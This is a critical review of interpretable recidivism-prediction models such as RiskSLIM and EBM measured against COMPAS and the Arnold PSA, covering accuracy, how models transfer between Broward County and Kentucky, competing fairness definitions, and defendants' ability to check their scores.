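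With the general problem included, RiskSLIM trails the best baseline by 0.016 to 0.058 in Broward and by 0.027 to 0.051 in Kentucky. In the main results, it scores below the better of random forest and XGBoost on all twelve Broward problems, although according to the paper's discussion it matches or beats the best black-box models there. In the second round, which used fewer inputs, it comes first on two of the twelve, violent and drug charges within six months.

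Part of the loss probably comes from ties, since a three-row table can give only four different scores.

Whether interpretability reduces accuracy depends on what counts as interpretable. A model shown as a set of curves on a screen loses almost no accuracy, while a table that a judge could memorise loses several hundredths of AUC. Summaries tend to merge the two. *From Arraignment to Resolution* (2026), for example, credits the study with showing that simple models, some short enough for a single page, can match black boxes and outperform COMPAS. The Additive Stumps model, which would fit on a page as 29 rows of decimals, comes close to matching the black boxes, but the three-row table does not.

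CART did surprisingly well in Kentucky after predicting rare outcomes poorly in 2017. It scored 0.763 for violent charges, which only 3.4% of people had. It had far more data this time, and the researchers scored its probabilities instead of its yes-or-no predictions. But they allowed trees up to ten questions deep, which can have 1,024 endpoints, so a CART model is not necessarily easy to read.

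### Against COMPAS and the PSA

The paper's summary states that its interpretable models are more accurate than COMPAS or the PSA. This is true of EBM in every comparison the paper reports. For any new charge within two years, EBM leads COMPAS by 0.033 in Broward and the PSA by 0.040 in Kentucky. For any new charge within six months, its lead is 0.013 over COMPAS and 0.055 over the PSA.

RiskSLIM's results are mixed. Over two years, it nearly ties with COMPAS in Broward, scoring 0.007 lower, and with the PSA in Kentucky, scoring 0.003 lower. For violent charges in Kentucky, it is level with the PSA, at 0.744 to 0.743. Over six months in Kentucky, it scores higher than the PSA, at 0.737 to 0.718 for any charge and 0.810 to 0.794 for violent charges. The six-month results may be more relevant to bail, since the average pretrial period in Kentucky is under four months.

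The tables give no result for COMPAS on violent crime. Wang and colleagues write that they compared their models with its violence score, but the entry is blank in both the 2020 manuscript and the version published in 2022. Their claim that the models beat COMPAS therefore rests on general recidivism in one county.

The comparison also favored the new models, which were trained on data from the same place as the people they were tested on, with the same definition of recidivism and the same time limit. The PSA was developed from cases across the country, and COMPAS apparently from people on parole. A model fitted to local data, interpretable or not, has an advantage over one developed elsewhere. A fairer test of the method would have refitted the PSA's seven factors to Kentucky's data.

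This matters because interpretable models usually compete with tools that are more like the PSA than like a black box. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, concludes that most risk tools in use around the world rely on older statistical techniques and that advanced machine learning appears to be rare.

### Moving a model to another place

Wang and colleagues also trained models in one place and tested them in the other, using only the inputs found in both datasets. When predicting any new charge within two years, the baseline models trained in Kentucky scored 0.035 to 0.060 lower in Broward than the same methods trained locally. The losses were larger in the other direction, at 0.051 to 0.086 for the baselines and 0.046 to 0.120 for the interpretable models. EBM lost the least and CART the most. Wang and colleagues conclude that models do not generalise well between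 regions, and that places should train their own and update them periodically.

The new models lost their lead over the existing tools when they were tested outside the place where they were trained. On the same two-year problem, all nine models trained in Kentucky scored below COMPAS in Broward, where the best reached 0.619 against COMPAS's 0.631. All nine trained in Broward scored below the PSA in Kentucky, where the best reached 0.704 against the PSA's 0.711. Most of the improvement over existing tools may therefore come from fitting a model to local data, which a court could do with either a points table or a black box.

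The authors attribute the losses to differences between the populations, especially in age. In Broward, the rate of reoffending is highest between the ages of about 18 and 29 and then falls, whereas in Kentucky it peaks in the early to mid 30s. They add that almost all of RiskSLIM's Broward tables use age and none of its Kentucky tables do. They are right about Broward, but two Kentucky tables do use age. The table for violent charges within two years gives a point for being 27 or under, and the table for felonies gives a point for being 43 or under.

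Age is a plausible cause, but at least two others could produce the same result. Models trained in Broward learn to predict charges but are tested in Kentucky on convictions, which the authors acknowledge may explain some of the discrepancy. The Broward models were also trained on only about 1,560 people, while the Kentucky models they are compared with were trained on some 200,000. This could explain why the losses are larger when Broward models are applied to Kentucky than the other way around.

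Some of the Broward results also suggest that sample size matters. In six of the twelve problems, trees trained on Kentucky data predicted better for Broward defendants than trees trained on Broward data, so for that method a large dataset from elsewhere was sometimes more useful than a small local one. Training on a random sample of 1,954 people from Kentucky would have shown how much of the loss in accuracy comes from size alone. Without such a test, the advice to train locally is sensible for a state with records like Kentucky's but much less certain for a single county.

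### What other researchers have found

In *Machine learning for violence prediction*, Kozhevnikova, Yukhnenko and colleagues (2025) reviewed 38 studies of black-box models that predict violence. They judged 31 to have a high risk of bias, often because the models had too few violent cases for the number of inputs. The 2022 study was the only one that took every step they required to limit bias, and one of only three that tested a model on outside data. This assessment covers only the 2022 study's black-box models, because the review excluded interpretable ones. Their advice still agrees with Rudin's on the main point, since they recommend simpler methods, such as logistic regression, for routine records with a moderate number of inputs. They would keep black boxes for large and complex data. They do not recommend using any of the models they reviewed.

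Models built on parole data from Georgia showed trade-offs between accuracy, fairness and interpretability, so the best model there depends on how much weight a user gives to each.

A more direct test comes from Catalonia, whose prisons have used a risk tool called RisCanvi since 2009. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) adapted SLIM to predict who would return to prison under a new sentence within five years. They compared it with CatBoost, a boosting method that an outside audit had recommended to replace RisCanvi. They trained both models on earlier releases and tested them on 1,881 people released in 2019, so their test shows how well a model trained on past releases predicts later ones, which neither of Rudin's studies does.

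The scores here are balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of reoffenders and non-reoffenders that a model classifies correctly. On the training data, CatBoost scored 78.1% and the points model 75.8%. On the 2019 releases, CatBoost's lead shrank to 0.7 percentage points (70.7% against 70.0%), about the size of the variation between runs. RisCanvi scored only 55.3% and missed 84% of those who reoffended. RisCanvi is itself a logistic regression, trained on a dataset one-seventeenth the size. Here too, the large improvement came from better data and refitting, and the choice between a points model and a black box made little difference.

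The drawback of the Rashomon effect for people being scored is that equally good models can disagree about them. Singh and Castillo also checked how often this happened among 78 points models with similar accuracy but quite different points. Two models picked at random gave the same prediction for 91% of people, and all 78 agreed on nearly 70%. Most of the disputed cases were close to the threshold. For disputed cases, they suggest using the model that gives the person the lowest risk, on the legal principle that doubt should favour the defendant. This kept balanced accuracy at 70.6% and cut the false positive rate from 43% to 28%, but raised the share of reoffenders missed from 17% to 31%.

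## Fairness and transparency compared with COMPAS and the Arnold PSA

In 2016, ProPublica objected that COMPAS's errors disadvantaged black defendants. Its *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* compared the scores of 7,214 Broward County defendants with their records over the next two years, counting a score of 5 or more as a prediction of reoffending. Among defendants who did not reoffend, 45% of black defendants had scored 5 or more, compared with 23% of white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, 48% of white defendants had scored below 5, compared with 28% of black defendants.

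Northpointe, the maker of COMPAS, replied that a high score meant much the same regardless of a defendant's race. ProPublica's own figures support this, since 63% of black defendants and 59% of white defendants with a score of 5 or more reoffended. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, argued that calibration is the right test of bias and that COMPAS passes it. ProPublica answered that the tool may serve judges well but looks very different to defendants it wrongly classifies as future criminals.

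There was also a mistake in ProPublica's data, but the main finding still holds. According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), the mistake raised the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1% but had little effect on the false positive and false negative rates.

### Why a calibrated score makes unequal errors

Both sides could be right about the numbers, because a score can mean the same thing in two groups and still make different mistakes in each. Suppose that in both groups, 50% of the people a tool rates "high" reoffend, and 10% of those it rates "low". The groups differ only in how many people get each rating:

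| | Group A (1,000 people) | Group B (1,000 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Rated high | 500, of whom 250 reoffend | 200, of whom 100 reoffend |
| Rated low | 500, of whom 50 reoffend | 800, of whom 80 reoffend |
| False positive rate | 250 of 700, or 36% | 100 of 820, or 12% |
| Share of reoffenders missed | 50 of 300, or 17% | 80 of 180, or 44% |

This is the pattern that ProPublica found. The general relation is

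FPR = TPR × p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v

where p is the share of the group who reoffend and v is the share of flagged people who do. If v is the same in both groups but p is not, the groups cannot have both the same TPR and the same FPR. In ProPublica's data, p was 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants.

A court could equalise the false positive rates by changing the ratings of 330 randomly chosen people in group A from high to low. But then 26% of A's low-rated people would reoffend, compared with 10% of B's, so a judge could no longer interpret a low rating the same way for both groups. Both kinds of equality are possible only if the score is perfect or the groups reoffend at the same rate. Which kind matters more is a moral and legal question.

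### The tests in the 2022 study

Wang and colleagues used two kinds of calibration. Group calibration requires people with the same score to reoffend at about the same rate in every group. Monotonic calibration requires the rate to rise whenever the score does. They also adapted a test for yes-or-no predictions into what they call balanced group AUC, which requires the AUC to be about the same in every group.

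Rudin and her coauthors left out tests that only apply to yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a tool flags the same share of each group. They also left out "fairness through unawareness", which only forbids using race or sex directly, because other inputs can stand in for them. They left out individual fairness, which requires similar treatment for similar people, because they did not want to decide who counts as similar.

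The most important omission is balance for the positive and negative class. It requires people who do not reoffend to have the same average score in every group, and likewise for those who do. This is ProPublica's complaint, restated for graded scores. Wang and colleagues point out that a model that counts prior offences will fail this test if one group has more of them on average. Whether that failure is unfair depends on whether the counts are biased, a question Wang and colleagues considered too subjective for their paper. But preferring calibration is also a subjective judgement, and it does not answer ProPublica's complaint.

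COMPAS would probably have passed the AUC test. ProPublica calculated a similar measure and found 62.5% for white defendants and 62.3% for black defendants, despite the large gap between their false positive rates.

### Results by race and sex in Kentucky

The Broward sample was too small to divide by race, sex and score, so all the fairness results come from Kentucky. These are the AUCs for any new charge within two years:

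| Group | PSA (raw NCA score) | EBM | RiskSLIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| African-American | 0.692 | 0.742 | 0.705 |
| Caucasian | 0.713 | 0.751 | 0.708 |
| Other | 0.653 | 0.696 | 0.620 |
| Female | 0.714 | 0.745 | 0.699 |
| Male | 0.709 | 0.753 | 0.712 |

RiskSLIM has the smallest gap in predictive performance between African-American and Caucasian defendants, at 0.003, but a model can have a small gap because it predicts equally poorly for everyone. EBM has a gap of 0.009, but it predicts better for African-American defendants than the other two tools do for any group in the table.

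Both interpretable models passed the two calibration tests for the two large racial groups and for men and women. The PSA's raw score passed below 10 but failed at higher values, probably because few people score 12 or 13. When converted to the PSA's six-point scale, the score passed throughout. The failure is therefore minor, though Kentucky's judges do see the raw score, along with a label of low, medium or high risk. The tests were also easier for RiskSLIM's table to pass, since it has only four possible scores and plenty of people at each.

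The models ranked differently on violent charges within two years. EBM, the more accurate of the two interpretable models, failed both kinds of calibration for race and for sex, while RiskSLIM roughly passed. The PSA's raw violence score passed except at its top value of 7, where the observed rate fell to zero, again probably because so few people had that score. The paper's summary covers only general recidivism, so it omits EBM's failure.

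All three tools did worse for the "other" group, which includes Asian and Indian defendants and makes up 2.49% of the sample. People in this group reoffended less often than others with the same score, so the tools overstated their risk. Wang and colleagues suggest that they had too little data on the group, which may be part of the reason. But the group has about 6,200 people, three times the whole Broward sample, and the PSA, which was developed on national data, has the same problem. Wang and colleagues' conclusion that the models are fair leaves this group out.

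The study did not test the fairness of any black-box model. It also did not test the fairness of COMPAS, because Kentucky's records have no COMPAS scores. Its abstract nevertheless states that interpretable models can do as well on fairness as non-interpretable methods and the risk assessment tools already in use. The results support that comparison only for the PSA.

Wang and colleagues did not try to correct the disparities they found. Some correction methods transform the inputs before training, which would turn "three prior arrests" into a number with no plain meaning. Others adjust the predictions afterwards, which adds a step that a reader of the table cannot follow, and some methods require a yes-or-no threshold. Wang and colleagues think the most promising approach is to build fairness into the quantity that the learning method minimises. But combining this with the limits that keep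 a model readable would require new algorithms.

### What a defendant could check

A defendant also needs to know whether their own score is correct. How much they could check depends on the tool:

| Tool | What goes into the score | What a defendant could check |
|---|---|---|
| RiskSLIM, Kentucky | Number of prior arrests, against three thresholds | The whole score, without a pencil |
| PSA | Nine facts with published points | The whole score, on paper |
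| Additive Stumps, Kentucky | 28 thresholds with decimal weights | The whole score, with a calculator |
| EBM | Dozens of curves, plus some for pairs of inputs | Each curve on a screen, but the total only with software |
| COMPAS | Answers from a pool of 137, with a secret formula | The answers, but not their effect |

Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) argue in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* that this kind of openness should take priority over statistical definitions of fairness, partly because data-entry errors are so common. They write that a 1% error rate could put multiple wrong entries on almost every questionnaire of more than 100 questions. This is an exaggeration, since about a quarter of 137-question forms would have no errors if mistakes were independent. But length does matter, since about 91% of nine-fact forms would have none.

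A parole board denied Glenn Rodríguez parole after a mistake on his COMPAS form. He noticed the mistake only afterwards and could not get the decision changed because he could not show that the mistake had affected his score. He could have recalculated the score if the COMPAS formula had been public.

In California, someone using a simple scoring system entered a much shorter criminal history than the defendant had. The defendant was released and killed a bystander before trial. Defendants have little reason to report a mistake in their favour, so a readable table protects the public only if a prosecutor or court officer checks it too.

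Rudin and colleagues also found people in the Broward data with long records and very low COMPAS scores. One had 22 arrests and 40 charges, including robbery with a deadly weapon, and the lowest possible score for violence. They suspect the inputs to COMPAS were wrong or missing, but cannot confirm this without its formula. Errors in the Broward data could also explain some of the mismatches. ProPublica linked scores to criminal records by name and date of birth, and found errors in 3.75% of a sample of 400 cases.

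The Wisconsin Supreme Court considered the secrecy of COMPAS after Eric Loomis argued that its use at his sentencing violated his right to due process. According to equivant's *Risk/Needs Assessments*, the court ruled unanimously in July 2016 that judges may consider the score within certain limits. Reports that include a score must carry a written warning, which should mention that the company has kept secret how it weights the factors.

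Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, quote the law professor Brandon Garrett on a weakness in this ruling. The court relied on judges' freedom to discount the score, but a judge understands the calculation no better than the defence does. For example, COMPAS's recidivism scores ignore the current charge, but a judge who does not know this might assume a low score already takes a kidnapping charge into account.

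### The dispute over how COMPAS uses race

ProPublica's second piece of evidence was a logistic regression that predicted whether a defendant would get a medium or high score. After controlling for age, sex, prior offences and later reoffending, ProPublica found that black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get such a score. Rudin and colleagues regard this regression as a misleading post-hoc explanation, because a model that uses race can imitate COMPAS even if COMPAS itself does not use race.

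Rudin and colleagues' argument depends on age. ProPublica grouped defendants as under 25, 25 to 45, or over 45. Northpointe's guide for practitioners describes a formula in which each year of age lowers the score by the same amount. To test this, Rudin and colleagues looked at the lowest raw score at each age, which should belong to people with no criminal history before the current arrest. These scores would form a straight line if the guide were right, but the lowest violence score falls by about 0.205 a year up to age 22, by 0.070 a year until about 34, and more slowly after that.

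ProPublica's age bands group an 18-year-old with a 24-year-old, although COMPAS seems to treat them very differently. The median age at assessment was 27 for black defendants and 33 for white defendants, so the regression could have attributed part of the effect of age to race.

Rudin and colleagues then subtracted their age curve from the scores and tried to predict what was left, with and without race. They conclude that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history. Adding race reduced the prediction error by 2–3% in all eight comparisons, which fits a weak dependence better than none. They reconstructed COMPAS without access to its formula, and they acknowledge that only the company could verify their reconstruction.

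Even if Rudin and colleagues are right about the regression, the unequal error rates remain. They reply that a rule predicting an arrest for everyone aged 24 or under also has a false positive rate about 10 percentage points higher for black defendants. The 2022 study calls this disparity similar to that of COMPAS, but ProPublica found a gap of about 21 points, so age alone accounts for perhaps half of the COMPAS gap. Rudin and colleagues cite other work in which a simple model with age and prior offences had as large a gap as COMPAS. This explains where the disparity could come from, but people can still disagree about whether it is fair.

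Two of the company's researchers, Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza, published a reply, which Rudin and colleagues quote in their rejoinder. Jackson and Mendoza called the guide's formula "clearly informal" and said it was never meant as a technical description. They also said that agencies using COMPAS already have full access to its variables and scoring process. Rudin and colleagues answered that any reader might take the guide's printed equation literally, and that "agencies" does not include the person being scored. The company's claim that the formula was informal rather helps Rudin and colleagues' case, since it suggests that outsiders could not rely on the published description.

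The two sides also disagree about how many inputs COMPAS has. In 2018, equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* stated that the risk assessment has "six inputs only" and that most of the 137 items concern a person's needs. Rudin and colleagues concede that the violence score uses at most 26 of them. The company may be counting scales, each of which combines several answers. By either count, the risk score is much shorter than the questionnaire, which weakens the objection that COMPAS is too complicated but not the objection that it is secret. (Arnold Ventures, whose PSA is a free alternative to COMPAS, partly funded both the 2020 article and the 2022 study.)

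### Biased records in a readable model

Making a model readable does not remove bias from its data. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary of *It's COMPASlicated* (Bao, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), a critique of risk assessment datasets, describes criminal justice data as the product of noisy measurements, individual judgements and local context. Suppose 30% of people in each of two neighbourhoods commit an offence, but police catch two-thirds of the offenders in one and one-third in the other. The recorded rates will be 20% and 10%. A model that predicts these rates will give the first neighbourhood twice the risk and still pass a calibration test, because the test uses the same records.

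Wang and colleagues counted only convictions in the Kentucky data, which excludes arrests that did not lead to a conviction. Differences in policing still affect the data, because someone the police never arrest cannot be convicted.

A readable model at least shows where the problem enters. Anyone can see that RiskSLIM's Kentucky table for general recidivism uses only prior arrests, and a court that distrusts those records can reject it. But rejecting the table would not provide better data, and Rudin and colleagues warn that without age and criminal history, no useful predictors may remain.

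### Whether readable scores lead to better decisions

In an article for a general audience, Rudin called transparent models "strictly better for the justice system in every possible way". Her two studies of prediction can't support a claim that broad, because neither showed scores to judges.

Wang and colleagues report that Megan Stevenson (2018) found a wider racial gap in pretrial release when Kentucky's courts used the PSA, apparently because judges in different counties applied the scores differently. Within a county, releases rose by similar amounts for black and white defendants.

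An invented example shows how this can happen. One county has 900 white and 100 black defendants, and its release rate rises by 10 percentage points for both groups. Another has 500 of each, and its rate rises by 2 points for both. In the two counties combined, the release rate rises by about 7 points for white defendants and 3 for black defendants, although neither county treated the two groups differently.

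Wang and colleagues infer that uniform use of the scores might have made release fairer across the state. That is plausible, but the PSA is already a simple points table, and judges still did not use it uniformly. They also cite a 2017 evaluation by Richard Berk as evidence that risk assessment has helped in practice. Berk's evaluation concerned machine-learning forecasts for a parole board, so it does not show that readable scores work better than black boxes.

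Judges would also find it hard to weigh outside facts against the points in RiskSLIM's short tables. In the Kentucky table, taking one point off a score of 2 for completing drug treatment would cut the predicted risk from 50% to 27%, and a judge couldn't tell from the table whether treatment has an effect that large. In their rejoinder, Rudin and colleagues mention a possible safeguard of letting judges adjust the estimate only downwards, for mitigating facts. This would prevent a judge from raising a defendant's score on a hunch, but it could make the scores less accurate if judges were too generous.
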